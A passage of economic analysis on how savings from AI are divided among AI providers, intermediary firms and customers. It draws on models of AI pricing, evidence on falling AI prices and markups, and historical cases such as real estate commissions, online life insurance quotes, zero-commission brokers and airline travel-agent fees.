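The access fee affects customers by reducing the number of firms. For a given national income, that number is inversely proportional to each firm's total fixed cost, so an access fee as large as all its other fixed costs would halve the number of firms. Customers would have less choice, which in the model, with the same markup of 1.25, is as bad for them as a rise of about 19 percent in the industry's prices.

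The provider cannot raise both fees without limit, because any firm can refuse AI and keep employing people. Athey and Scott Morton use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept. Suppose a firm spends $10 to serve one customer without AI, and $4 on skilled labor plus the usage fee with AI. If there is no access fee, the firm will pay a usage fee of up to $6. If the access fee equals its other fixed costs, the highest usage fee it will pay falls to about $4.40.

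Capping only one of the fees therefore moves the provider along the frontier but leaves its power intact. If a regulator limited the usage fee to $3 in this example, the provider could raise the access fee to about 3.2 times the firm's other fixed costs before firms stopped using AI (holding wages constant). Prices would fall, but so many firms would close that the loss of choice would cancel out customers' gain from lower prices. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulation has to cover both fees.

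The problem is worse in Athey and Scott Morton's model than in a textbook market with a fixed number of buyers, because firms can enter and leave, so an access fee also does damage. In the textbook market, a monopolist would keep its usage fee close to cost, so that its buyers sold as much as possible, and would collect its profit through the access fee. Customers would at least get low prices.

Their equations also imply that when the provider charges the most that firms will pay, the benefit to customers of lower unit costs exactly offsets the loss from having fewer firms, apart from the effects of changes in wages and income. Customers as a group therefore gain nothing from the technology itself, even though firms everywhere have adopted it.

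Displaced workers may fare worse. When AI arrives at a low price, they lose their jobs in the first industry and earn less in the second. In the main model, they don't benefit if AI then becomes more expensive. More expensive machines normally make workers more attractive to employers, but a firm that has switched to AI won't switch back over a small increase in the fee. The increase only raises the prices that the workers pay as consumers. Athey and Scott Morton call this combination "double harm."

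Displaced workers are most likely to suffer the second loss if they and skilled workers can easily do each other's jobs in the second industry. But if that industry needs the two groups in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price may leave displaced workers better off, because it also moves some skilled workers there and raises demand for workers to work alongside them.

The model is deliberately simple and has only one AI provider. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that this provider might be restrained by open AI models (which anyone may download and run) or by competitors that quickly imitate it. They also acknowledge that limiting an AI company's profits too severely could reduce its incentive to develop better systems.

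Many intermediaries will buy AI from a company that builds on another developer's model, and that company can add its own markup. A law firm, for example, may buy a legal assistant from Harvey or Thomson Reuters, which build theirs on OpenAI's models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing companies that adapt its AI and sell it on. In the model, cheaper computing raises the provider's profit and the final buyers' surplus, but the two companies may earn less.

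In the same model, measures that sharpen price competition between those two companies help buyers only when computing or data preparation is fairly expensive. Lower prices leave the companies less to gain from improving their products, so they spend less on adapting the AI, and quality falls. Policies that make companies compete on quality, such as bans on false claims about what an AI product can do, always help buyers in this model.

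### Would it help if AI companies held their prices down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as to make a profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what prices a company with such aims should charge if it has a monopoly over an AI that can do some kind of human work. They start from the standard rule for a profit-maximizing monopolist and multiply it by a factor M:

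*(price − marginal cost) / price = M / demand elasticity*

A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. If it also values the benefits to everyone else, M falls toward zero, where price equals marginal cost. Concern about disrupting the labor market raises M, because a higher price slows the replacement of workers.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate this for 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do the work at half the cost of a human. For work that costs $100 when people do it, the AI provider's cost is therefore $50. A provider that sought only to maximize profit would charge about $66 at first, a markup of 32 percent over cost. As workers left the occupation, the provider would face less competition from them and raise its price to $75. A provider willing to give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to society would charge about $57.50 at first and $60 in the long run.

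They conclude that a socially minded AI monopolist should price closer to cost, except perhaps in the first years, while displaced workers look for other jobs. They therefore disagree with economists who recommend taxing AI to protect workers. Such a tax makes sense if AI is cheap to begin with, but a monopolist already restricts its use by charging too much, and a tax would raise the price further. Even a government that cared equally about overall welfare and a stable labor market would want initial markups of only about 7 percent on AI that replaces low-paid workers and less than 1 percent on AI that replaces high-paid ones.

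This result arises partly because protecting low-paid jobs is a bad way to help poor households. The average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of the income distribution, and many of the poorest households have no earnings from work.

The size of the recommended price cut depends on how much weight the company gives to other people's gains. Lehr and Restrepo chose that weight as an illustration, without claiming to know how AI executives think. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a company their advice applies to, although they advise it to earn less than it could.

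Competition makes such restraint less important. Under the same assumptions, two AI companies that cared only about profit would end up with a long-run markup of 20 percent, the same as the socially minded monopolist's. Four would end up with about 9 percent. One new competitor would therefore help buyers as much in the long run as the monopolist's goodwill, without requiring them to trust anyone's intentions.

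Intermediaries are a harder problem for the argument. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the firms that use AI are perfectly competitive, so every dollar the provider forgoes reaches the people who buy the final product. But in the example with two markups, if the provider cut its fee by $1, customers would save only 25 cents, and the supplier and the intermediary would keep the other 75. An AI company that lowered its prices to benefit the public would therefore mostly benefit other companies.

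### What has happened to AI prices

No AI provider has the monopoly that these economic models assume. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six companies with top-tier models in March 2026, based on ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The top four were within 25 points of each other, a gap at which people would prefer the higher-rated model only about 54 percent of the time. With quality so similar, competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

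The price of AI has fallen sharply. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. A score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, a small fraction of a cent. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

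AI costs fall much faster on some tasks than on others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another.

Suppose an intermediary pays $4 a sale for AI that saves it $6 of other costs. If the price of the same AI fell 13-fold within a year, the fee would drop to about 31 cents and the net saving would rise from $2 to $5.69. The AI provider's share would almost disappear, and the main question would be how suppliers, intermediaries and customers divide the gain.

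Entry into the market has also been rapid. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales of AI to businesses through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models. Between January and December 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies and groups creating them rose from 43 to 85. The number of firms that run models on their own computers and sell access to them rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Sometimes more than 20 of these firms offer the same open model, which is close to textbook competition.

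Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, so falling prices don't prove that AI providers earn little. In their 2026 journal article on the same market, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A German newsletter, *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes their three reasons for the fall: more efficient models, better hardware and operations, and competition. The first two reduce costs, and the published figures don't separate their effect from that of competition.

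The market for closed models, which customers can use only on terms set by their creators, looks less competitive than the market for open ones. Demirer and colleagues counted ten creators of closed models in both April and December 2025. Closed models mostly keep their launch price. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. Open models account for less than 30 percent of the text that customers process, even though they cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

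Buyers who pay ten times as much for closed models presumably get something for it, such as reliability or skills that benchmarks don't measure. The price difference may also include a large markup, but we can't say how large without data on what closed models cost to run. Stanford HAI reports that the performance gap between open and closed models briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

One reason the leading AI companies may be able to keep their customers is that their own models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). In the science test example, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one.

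Lower prices do not necessarily reduce an intermediary's AI bill either. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid for a given amount of text stayed roughly constant, because they kept moving to better models. They also estimate that the short-run elasticity of demand is just above one, so a price cut leaves total spending about the same or slightly higher. An intermediary that paid $4 a sale for AI last year may be paying $4 now for a better system. Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on what it adds. If it only gives documents extra polish that clients hardly notice, nobody gains except the provider, which still collects its $4.

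Demirer and colleagues cover only AI that businesses pay for by usage, and their OpenRouter data come disproportionately from young technology firms and programmers. An insurer or a law firm is more likely to buy finished software at a yearly rate per employee. That rate can stay high while the cost of the AI inside the software falls to almost nothing, in which case the software company keeps the saving. A per-employee rate also works like an access fee, at least until the firm's headcount changes, so it does little to lower the price of the next sale. The price of raw AI is therefore only weak evidence of what most intermediaries pay.

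Firms that use AI also have costs that no AI provider controls. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) stresses that firms have to redesign their work and train their staff before AI becomes fully productive. Some of the saving will go to the consultants and employees who do this.

Today's AI prices may not last. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets simple charges per unit of use as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, some of what intermediaries now save comes from the AI companies' investors, and providers may try to recover it later. Intermediaries could be in a weaker position by then. An intermediary that can still return to its old staff will refuse a fee above the $6 they cost. Once those people have left, it might pay $8 or $10 to avoid recruiting and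 training replacements. The monopolist in Lehr and Restrepo's model similarly raises its markup over time as the workers it competes with move to other occupations.

A usable open model would limit such increases. If it can do the same work for $1 a sale, an intermediary will pay a closed provider at most $1 plus whatever the closed model's better performance is worth to it, even if few of its old staff remain. The Toulouse economists expect closed providers to have to cut prices mainly for customers in the middle of the market, because those who need little will take the cheap open model and those who need the best will stay with the expensive closed one. Routine claims handling and load booking seem likely to fall in the cheap or middle part of the market, and the hardest legal work in the expensive part.

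## What concentration and new entry do to the split

After suppliers and AI providers have taken their part of a saving, competition among intermediaries decides how much of the rest reaches customers. The number of firms, which people often use to judge that competition, matters but is a poor guide to who gains. Even if a few insurers hold most of a market, they may not keep what AI saves them. A count of firms also leaves out new entrants, which can push prices down or use up the saving themselves.

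### Concentration, markup and profit

Concentration is how much of a market's sales a few firms hold. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Five equal firms give 5 × 20², or 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. A markup is the gap between price and marginal cost, as a percentage of marginal cost, so a firm that charges $100 when its marginal cost is $88 has a markup of 13.6 percent. Profit is what remains after the firm has also covered its fixed costs.

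These measures can move in different directions. Suppose the five quantity-setting firms from the pass-through example each make 10,000 sales and have $70,000 of fixed costs a year. AI cuts a firm's marginal cost from $88 to $82, but the AI provider charges a flat $30,000 a year.

| | HHI | Price | Average markup | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | $100 | 13.6% | $250,000 |
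| One firm uses AI | 2,077 | $99 | 14.8% | $264,000 |
| All five use AI | 2,000 | $95 | 15.9% | $204,000 |

When one firm adopts AI, it takes customers from the others. Concentration and the average markup both rise, yet customers pay less. Once all five firms have adopted it, the markup is higher still, because the price has fallen by less than marginal cost has, but profits are 18 percent lower than at the start. A firm that refused the AI while the other four used it would make about 6,700 sales at a margin of $8 and lose money. Customers and the AI provider gain and the firms lose, so the higher markups are not evidence that the firms gained at their customers' expense.

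Concentration can rise because competition has become tougher. Suppose a market has 50,000 sales a year and each firm has $70,000 of annual overheads. At a margin of $12 per sale, the market can support eight firms. If comparison websites push the margin down to $7, it can support only five. The HHI rises from 1,250 to 2,000, and customers pay $5 less per sale.

### From a concentrated market to a kept saving

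The argument that intermediaries in concentrated markets will keep the saving requires three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the few firms holding most of the market have power over the price, that firms with this power pass on little of a saving, and that they keep the rest.

Measured concentration depends on how the market is defined, which is often unclear. If ten cities of equal size each have their own monopoly insurer, there are ten equal firms nationally and the HHI is 1,000. If five of them then expand into every city and the other five close, the national HHI doubles to 2,000, but the HHI in each city falls from 10,000 to 2,000. The city figure is the relevant one for customers, who choose among the insurers available locally. In *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, a review of the research, Miller (2024) raises the possibility that concentration in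 narrowly defined American markets has been falling.

Firms' power over the price depends on why the market is concentrated. A few firms may be large because they are cheaper or better, in which case customers have already gained from their growth. Or something may keep other firms out, such as a license, a capital requirement or data that nobody else has. The HHI can be identical in both cases, but competition is much less likely to erode a firm's savings in the second. The first case can also become the second if a firm that grew by being cheaper later uses its size to keep rivals out.

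The link from market power to pass-through is weaker than it sounds. For n identical firms that choose quantities, with constant marginal cost, the pass-through rate of an industry-wide saving is

*ρ = n / (n + 1 − κ)*

where κ is the curvature of demand. With linear demand (κ = 0), this gives the familiar n/(n + 1), and more firms mean more pass-through. If κ is 1, the price falls by exactly the amount of the saving, whether there is one firm or fifty. If κ is 1.5, a monopolist cuts its price by $2 for each dollar saved and five firms cut theirs by only $1.11. Customers are still better off with five firms, because the price is lower to begin with, but their extra gain from AI is smaller.

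Nor does an intermediary necessarily keep what it doesn't pass on, since its supplier or AI provider may take it.

### Have American markups risen?

If American firms had been widening their markups for decades, that would be some reason to expect them to keep savings from AI. The best-known evidence that they have is by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. Marginal cost does not appear in company accounts, so they infer the markup from how a firm uses an input it can adjust freely:

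*markup ratio = output elasticity × sales / spending on the input*

The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output when a firm uses 1 percent more of the input. If it is 0.9, and the firm spends $75 on the input for every $100 of sales, the ratio of price to marginal cost is 0.9 × 100/75 = 1.2, so the price is 20 percent above marginal cost. The main measure of the input is the cost of goods sold, an accounting category for the direct costs of what a firm sells. The method requires no assumption about how firms compete.

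In data on publicly traded companies, De Loecker and colleagues found that the average markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Overheads also rose, from 15 to 21 percent of total cost, but not by enough to explain the increase, since the average profit rate rose from about 1 percent of sales to about 8 percent. The median markup didn't change. A minority of firms with high markups raised them further, and sales shifted toward such firms.

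Critics have questioned which costs belong in the calculation. An article in ProMarket (2018) on an earlier version of the study reports that the increase largely disappears if selling and administrative costs also count as variable costs. The choice greatly affects the markups measured for intermediaries. On the $100 sale, counting only the supplier's $80 gives a markup of 25 percent, while adding the intermediary's own $8 of marginal cost gives 13.6 percent. AI could also raise the measured markup without changing price or profit if it replaces staff whose pay is included in the calculation with software whose cost is left out.

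A more damaging criticism is that the study dropped 27 percent of the observations and the article did not mention it. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu found this in the study's computer code and reported it in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment* (2026). The dropped observations had no figure for capital or for selling and administrative costs. Firms without a figure for selling and administrative costs tended to have lower markups, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out exaggerated the rise in markups. With those firms included and finance and insurance left out, the average markup rose only from just under 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent in 2016.

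The analysis leaves out finance and insurance because the data count a financial firm's interest income as sales but usually omit its interest payments from costs. This distortion gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 267 percent in 2011 and 2,130 percent in 2016. The estimates for insurers, which would be especially useful here, are therefore among the least reliable.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that odd figures from some pharmaceutical companies had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got much the same answer. That seems to answer the objection about pharmaceutical data, but it doesn't settle whether market power has grown. Baker and Scott Morton argue in ProMarket that it has, saying that several studies with different methods and weaknesses support that conclusion.

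Although their headline estimates differ, both sides find that sales have moved toward firms with high markups, and neither finds that the median markup has risen. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, also attributes much of the increase in the average markup to this shift. The markup data therefore give little reason to think that the typical intermediary has become better at keeping cost savings. Large firms whose costs are well below their rivals' deserve more attention.

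### Large firms with lower costs

When sales shift toward high-markup firms, the average markup can rise even as every firm cuts its markup and every customer pays less. Suppose one broker has a marginal cost of $88 and a markup of 10 percent, so it charges $96.80. Another has better technology, a marginal cost of $70 and a markup of 30 percent, so it charges $91. They have equal sales, so the average markup is 20 percent. Both then cut their markups by two percentage points, which lowers their prices to $95.04 and $89.60, and the cheaper broker's share of sales grows to 80 percent. The average markup rises to 24 percent. In their full sample without finance, Benkard and colleagues found that markups within firms fell on average, but the movement of sales between firms more than offset the fall.

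Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, tested this kind of explanation with American census data on individual firms since 1982. They hypothesized that workers receive a smaller share of national income than they used to because globalization or new technology shifts sales to the most productive firms, which spend a smaller part of their revenue on labor. If so, labor's share should fall most in the industries where concentration rises most, and mainly because sales move between firms rather than because labor's share falls at the average firm. They found evidence for both predictions and for similar patterns in other countries.

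These results are consistent with concentration that comes from efficiency, but they don't rule out barriers. A firm may win customers because its costs are lower, then price just below what its less efficient rivals can afford to charge. In the example, the lower-cost broker could charge almost $95 and still undercut the other. Most of its $18 cost advantage would then be profit until another firm matched the technology.

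The split therefore depends a lot on whether smaller rivals can buy the same technology or the large firm has built it for its own use. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that cheaper use of models, smaller models and rented computing lower barriers to entry, although access to chips and the largest cloud services remains a bottleneck.

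The evidence so far suggests that large firms gain most from AI. Marciniak cites a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues, which found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, that these gains were concentrated among larger firms, and that AI investment was associated with rising industry concentration. This association can't show that customers lost out, since the large firms may have grown by charging less. The findings also may not apply to the many intermediaries that now rent the same AI tools as their rivals rather than investing in their own.

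### Entry when the price can fall

If the price can move, entry usually passes more of a saving on to customers. In the quantity-setting example, each firm earned a profit of $50,000 before AI, so others would want to join. With linear demand, a firm's sales are its margin divided by b, where b is the amount by which the price falls when total sales rise by one unit (here $0.0012). Its yearly earnings before fixed costs are therefore the square of the margin divided by b. Entry stops when those earnings just cover its fixed costs, F:

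*p − c = √(bF)*

With fixed costs of $70,000, the margin settles at about $9.17. This margin doesn't depend on marginal cost, so when AI cuts every firm's marginal cost by $6, the price eventually falls by the full $6. With the number of firms held at five, the price fell by $5.

Entry can also pass savings in fixed costs on to customers. If AI cuts each firm's yearly overheads from $70,000 to $10,000, the number of firms rises from about seven to about twenty, the margin falls to $3.46, and the price drops by about $5.70. If the original firms had continued to serve the market alone, the saving in overheads would have been $7.86 a sale. The extra firms' overheads use up a little over $2 of that, and customers get the rest. The $2 isn't necessarily wasted, because some customers may value having more firms to choose from.

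### Entry when the commission is fixed

Now suppose the price doesn't fall. Ten intermediaries share a market of 100,000 sales a year, and by custom they all charge a commission of $20 a sale. Each has staff and offices that can handle 10,000 sales a year. Running such a firm costs $200,000 a year, including a normal return for the owners, and each firm takes in $200,000. AI then halves the cost to $100,000.

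At first each firm makes an extra $100,000 a year. But anyone can open a firm, and new ones enter until there are twenty. Each then handles 5,000 sales, takes in $100,000 and spends $100,000. Customers still pay $20, and no firm makes more profit than before. The industry again spends $2 million a year, half of it on idle capacity, because the costs of ten unnecessary firms have used up the $1 million that AI saved.

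The outcome is less extreme if newcomers are harder to attract. Autor's *Lecture Note 9 — Applied Competitive Analysis* presents a model in which each additional entrant gives up more to join. Suppose, for example, that the eleventh firm needs $104,000 a year to make entry worthwhile, the twelfth $108,000, and so on. Entry now stops at sixteen firms, each of which takes in $125,000. Of the $1 million saving, the ten original firms keep $250,000. The six new firms take in $750,000, but $684,000 of that only covers what they gave up to enter. About two-thirds of the saving is therefore wasted, and the remaining third is profit.

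Autor explains that new entry is wasteful because people give up useful work elsewhere to divide the same sales among more firms. Limiting the number of firms would prevent this waste, but the existing firms would then keep the whole saving and customers would still get nothing.

New firms that can't compete on price may answer the phone faster or advertise more. Customers benefit from faster service but gain very little from more advertising.

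### American real estate agents

Real estate agents are the standard real-world case. American agents have traditionally charged the seller about 6 percent of a home's price, which the seller's agent and the buyer's agent usually split. Becoming an agent is fairly easy. When house prices double, the fee for each sale doubles too, although the work hardly changes. For the agents, this is much like having their costs halve relative to their fee.

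Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, compared American cities to see where the extra money went. Where land became more expensive, the share of people working as agents rose, each agent sold fewer houses per hour worked, and agents' real wages did not change. Hsieh's slides on the research, *The Tragedy of the Commission*, illustrate this with two cities.

| | Typical house price | Houses sold per agent | Commission per agent at 6 percent |
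|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1980 | $100,000 | 6 | $36,000 |
| Boston, 1990 | $200,000 | 3.3 | $39,600 |
| Minneapolis, 1980 | $100,000 | 7 | $42,000 |
| Minneapolis, 1990 | $100,000 | 6.6 | $39,600 |

The last column is simple multiplication. By 1990, a house in Boston cost twice as much as one in Minneapolis, but a Boston agent sold half as many, so agents in the two cities earned the same.

Hsieh estimates that the waste across 282 metropolitan areas in 1990 was $8.2 billion, about half of the $16 billion that agents earned. The estimate uses Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark for an efficient city. Agents spent much of their time finding clients, and Hsieh's examples of how they did so are cold calls, notepads with the agent's picture on them and free pumpkins.

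Hsieh and Moretti couldn't completely rule out that agents in expensive cities provided better service, which would make the extra time less wasteful. But they found that buyers in more expensive cities spent only slightly longer searching and that houses there sold faster. Neither finding suggests that each sale needed much more of an agent's time.

Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, reached a similar conclusion from data on individual agents in Greater Boston. They estimated a model of agents' decisions to enter and leave, and used it to simulate halving the commission. In the simulation, the average agent sold 73 percent more houses and consumers gained about $2 billion. They also found that low-cost programs to publish agents' past performance could raise productivity, because customers would spread their business over fewer weak agents.

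Autor thinks collusion is the only plausible explanation for why competition among all these agents didn't bring the commission down. Agents could see on the shared listing service what each seller was offering the buyer's agent, and could avoid houses whose sellers offered less. *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, a summary of research from the McCombs School of Business, reports that homes in the lowest commission group took 33 percent longer to sell than those in the highest. Banerjee and Paciorek (2025), in *Commissions and Omissions*, a note for the Federal Reserve, put more weight on local custom. In the New York area, for example, the usual rate for a buyer's agent was 2 percent rather than 3. But they agree that custom lasts because a seller who departs from it risks a slow sale.

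Technology has made little difference to real estate agents' commissions. Searching listings used to be a large part of an agent's job, but buyers can now do it themselves on websites such as Zillow. Banerjee and Paciorek found that the average rate offered to buyers' agents fell only from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent in the early 2020s. Rising house prices could account for more than half of that decline, since agents may accept a lower percentage of a larger sum. The fee on a typical house rose in dollars.

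### After the 2024 settlement

In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade body, agreed to pay $418 million to settle lawsuits by home sellers, and that August it changed its rules. Sellers' agents may no longer advertise a commission for the buyer's agent on the listing service, and buyers must sign an agreement stating what their agent will earn. If the old rules had been holding commissions up, commissions should have fallen since. Some studies predicted cuts of up to half, according to The Real Deal's *Much ado about nothing* (2025).

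The average commission for buyers' agents tracked by the brokerage Redfin was 2.43 percent when NAR announced the settlement and 2.36 percent in the quarter when the new rules took effect. WRE News' *Average Buyer's Agent Commission Up Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (2025) reports that Redfin's average was back at 2.43 percent by the second quarter of 2025 and was 2.42 percent in the third. The temporary dip was worth $280 on a $400,000 house. Other data collected by The Real Deal showed either no change or a relative fall of about 2 percent, which would take a rate of 2.50 percent to 2.45 percent.

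A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026, so the new rules will probably stay (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*). Homebuyers had still not seen the savings in December (Ostrowski, 2026, *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money*).

One likely reason is that customers don't use their new options. In a July 2026 survey of 500 recent sellers, only 33 percent of those with an agent had asked for a lower rate, and 59 percent of all sellers didn't know they could decline to pay the buyer's agent. Dickerson (2026), in *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions*, adds that sellers who do ask have a good chance of success. Agents can also still use channels outside the listing service to tell each other what a seller will pay, according to the Federal Reserve note (quoted in Real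 Estate News, 2025). The requirement for a written agreement was never very promising, because fifteen states had already introduced one and Banerjee and Paciorek found no effect on rates there.

Even so, the settlement may have reduced excess entry a little. Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang found a small increase in buyers without an agent and a shift of business toward experienced and busy agents. The most active agents' market share rose by 3.5 percent among sellers and 2.2 percent among buyers. Duarte and Zhang consider this consistent with "less inefficiency from free entry" (quoted in Burdick 2025, *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents*), though they could not entirely rule out other causes, such as the slow housing market. If the shift lasts and the commission doesn't change, the gain goes to busy agents rather than to home buyers and sellers.

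Even if commissions fall, the people meant to benefit might not. Buyers will one day be sellers, so a house that costs $10,000 less to resell is worth more to them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2024), in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare*, built a model of the housing market around this point and concluded that lower commissions tend to raise house prices. Current owners would then receive part of the gain, at the expense of first-time buyers. However, another model, which Banerjee and Paciorek cite, predicts lower house prices.

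AI may lower commissions, which the settlement hasn't done. Han (2026) reports in *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms* that the consultancy Alloy Advisors expects AI to put pressure on commissions, which the firm estimates at $23,000 on the resale of a $400,000 home. That is plausible if buyers and sellers use AI to negotiate, or to manage without an agent. But if AI mainly lowers agents' own costs, Boston's experience suggests that more agents will share the same commissions.

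## What earlier information technology did to intermediaries' prices

Websites took over much of what American real estate agents used to do, but commissions hardly moved. Over roughly the same period, term life insurance became much cheaper, stockbrokers stopped charging commissions, and airlines stopped paying them to most travel agents. The technology was similar in these cases, so something else must explain the different results.

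### Comparison websites and life insurance

By 1996, Americans could compare life insurance prices on new websites. Visitors entered their age, medical history and the amount of cover they wanted, and within seconds received dozens of quotes that previously only brokers could collect. Buyers still took a blood test and bought the policy offline. The websites made comparing insurers almost effortless but hardly changed insurers' own costs.

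Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, measured the Internet's effect on the price of term life insurance, which pays out only if the person dies within a set period. They had data on nearly 11,000 policies sold between 1992 and 1997, but the data did not show which buyers had looked online. They therefore used a separate survey of almost 100,000 people to estimate how many people of a given age in a given state used the Internet and had researched insurance online. They then checked whether prices fell faster for groups that went online faster.

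Prices fell faster for those groups. The price of an identical policy fell by about 32 percent between 1992 and 1997 in California, Virginia and Washington, where Internet use was highest, and by about 13 percent in four Southern states with low use. Brown and Goolsbee estimate that the growth of Internet use from 1995 to 1997 lowered term life prices by 8 to 15 percent. Buyers spent $1.44 billion on new term policies in 1995, so the gain to customers was about $115 million to $215 million a year.

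The best evidence that the websites caused the fall comes from whole life insurance, which lasts until death and includes a savings account. These policies differ too much for a simple price list, and the websites left them out. By 1995, term and whole life prices had fallen by almost the same amount. Over the next two years, term prices dropped steeply while whole life prices did not fall. Rising Internet use had no effect on term prices before 1996, when there were no comparison sites. A general improvement in health or in insurers' efficiency would not produce this pattern.

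The data do not include the insurers' names, so some buyers may have moved to cheaper companies with worse service without the data showing it. This matters less for term life than for most products, because buyers mainly want the company to pay out, and state guarantee funds partly cover the risk that it can't.

Insurers' costs did not have to fall for these prices to fall. In the earlier example of two firms with a marginal cost of $88 and customers who will pay up to $112, the average price is $97.60 if 60 percent of customers compare prices. If a website raises that share to 80 percent, the average price falls to $92.80. Most of the customers' gain is the firms' loss, and Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age* mentions insurers' lost profits alongside consumers' savings. With the website, customers would also gain more from later cost savings, because in this model each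 dollar saved would lower the average price by 80 cents instead of 60.

People who never looked online may have gained too. When the share of a group researching insurance online rose by one percentage point, the group's prices fell by about 2.5 percent, which is hard to explain if only those who looked online paid less. Brown and Goolsbee didn't press this point because their measure of online research was rough. They also found that prices for similar people varied more at first, and converged only once more than about 5 percent of a group had researched insurance online.

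### Share trading

Stockbrokers' commissions fell to zero. An order that once took a phone call to a salesperson now passes through a computer, so handling one more costs very little. Brokers had been free to compete on price since the United States abolished fixed commissions in 1975, every large broker could buy similar technology, and a share of a given company is the same whoever arranges the purchase. In October 2019 Charles Schwab cut its online commission from $4.95 to zero, and its main competitors followed within days. Robinhood, a trading app, had charged no commission from the start.

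Brokers still have to pay for staff and offices, and they earn that money elsewhere. They keep much of the interest on the cash in customers' accounts. Trading firms called wholesalers also pay many brokers for the chance to fill customers' orders, an arrangement known as payment for order flow. The wholesaler earns the small gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, and gives the broker part of it.

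Suppose the broker receives 0.4 cents a share and the customer gets a price that is worse by the same amount. This costs the customer 40 cents on an order for 100 shares and $20 on an order for 5,000. Compared with the old $4.95 commission, free trading would then save the customer money on small orders but cost more on large ones.

The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2020 that Robinhood's customers had received worse prices than other brokers' customers did, and that this had cost them $34.1 million even after subtracting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

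However, payment for order flow may not be the main reason that prices differ between brokers. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, placed about 85,000 orders simultaneously through accounts at several brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07 percent to 0.46 percent of the sum traded, because wholesalers gave some brokers' customers better prices than others'. The size of the payments didn't explain the differences. Customers can easily see that the commission is zero, but few would notice the gap between the best and worst accounts, which on a $10,000 purchase and sale is $39, or about four times what Schwab would have charged in commissions on the two trades before 2019.

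Most small investors probably still gained from the fall in commissions. Competition was very effective at lowering commissions, which customers could see, but less effective at lowering the price they couldn't see.

### Travel agencies

Airlines used to pay travel agents about 10 percent of the fare. In February 1995 Delta capped the commission at $50 for a domestic round trip, and other large American airlines did the same. They cut the standard rate to 8 percent in 1997 and 5 percent in 1999, and in 2002 they stopped paying standard commissions. The Internet helps explain why the airlines could keep cutting commissions, but it can't explain the first cut, because hardly anyone bought tickets online in early 1995.

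In the bargaining model described earlier, the agent's fee depends on each side's alternative. Suppose an airline spends $30 to sell a $400 ticket through its own telephone staff. It will pay an agent up to $30 for the same sale, plus something for any passenger the agent wins from a rival. If a website cuts the airline's own cost of selling the ticket to $5, the most it will pay the agent falls by $25. An agent who has also become more efficient can survive on a lower fee, but gains no bargaining power from it.

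The airlines received the saving on commissions first. Agents responded by charging travelers a fee, so someone who kept using an agent might pay $25 on top of a $400 ticket, unless the fare fell. Someone who booked online avoided the fee but did the agent's work for free. Commissions were a marginal cost for all airlines, so in theory competition should have turned much of the saving into lower fares. But fares also changed with fuel prices and with the collapse in demand after September 2001, so the effect of lower commissions is hard to isolate.

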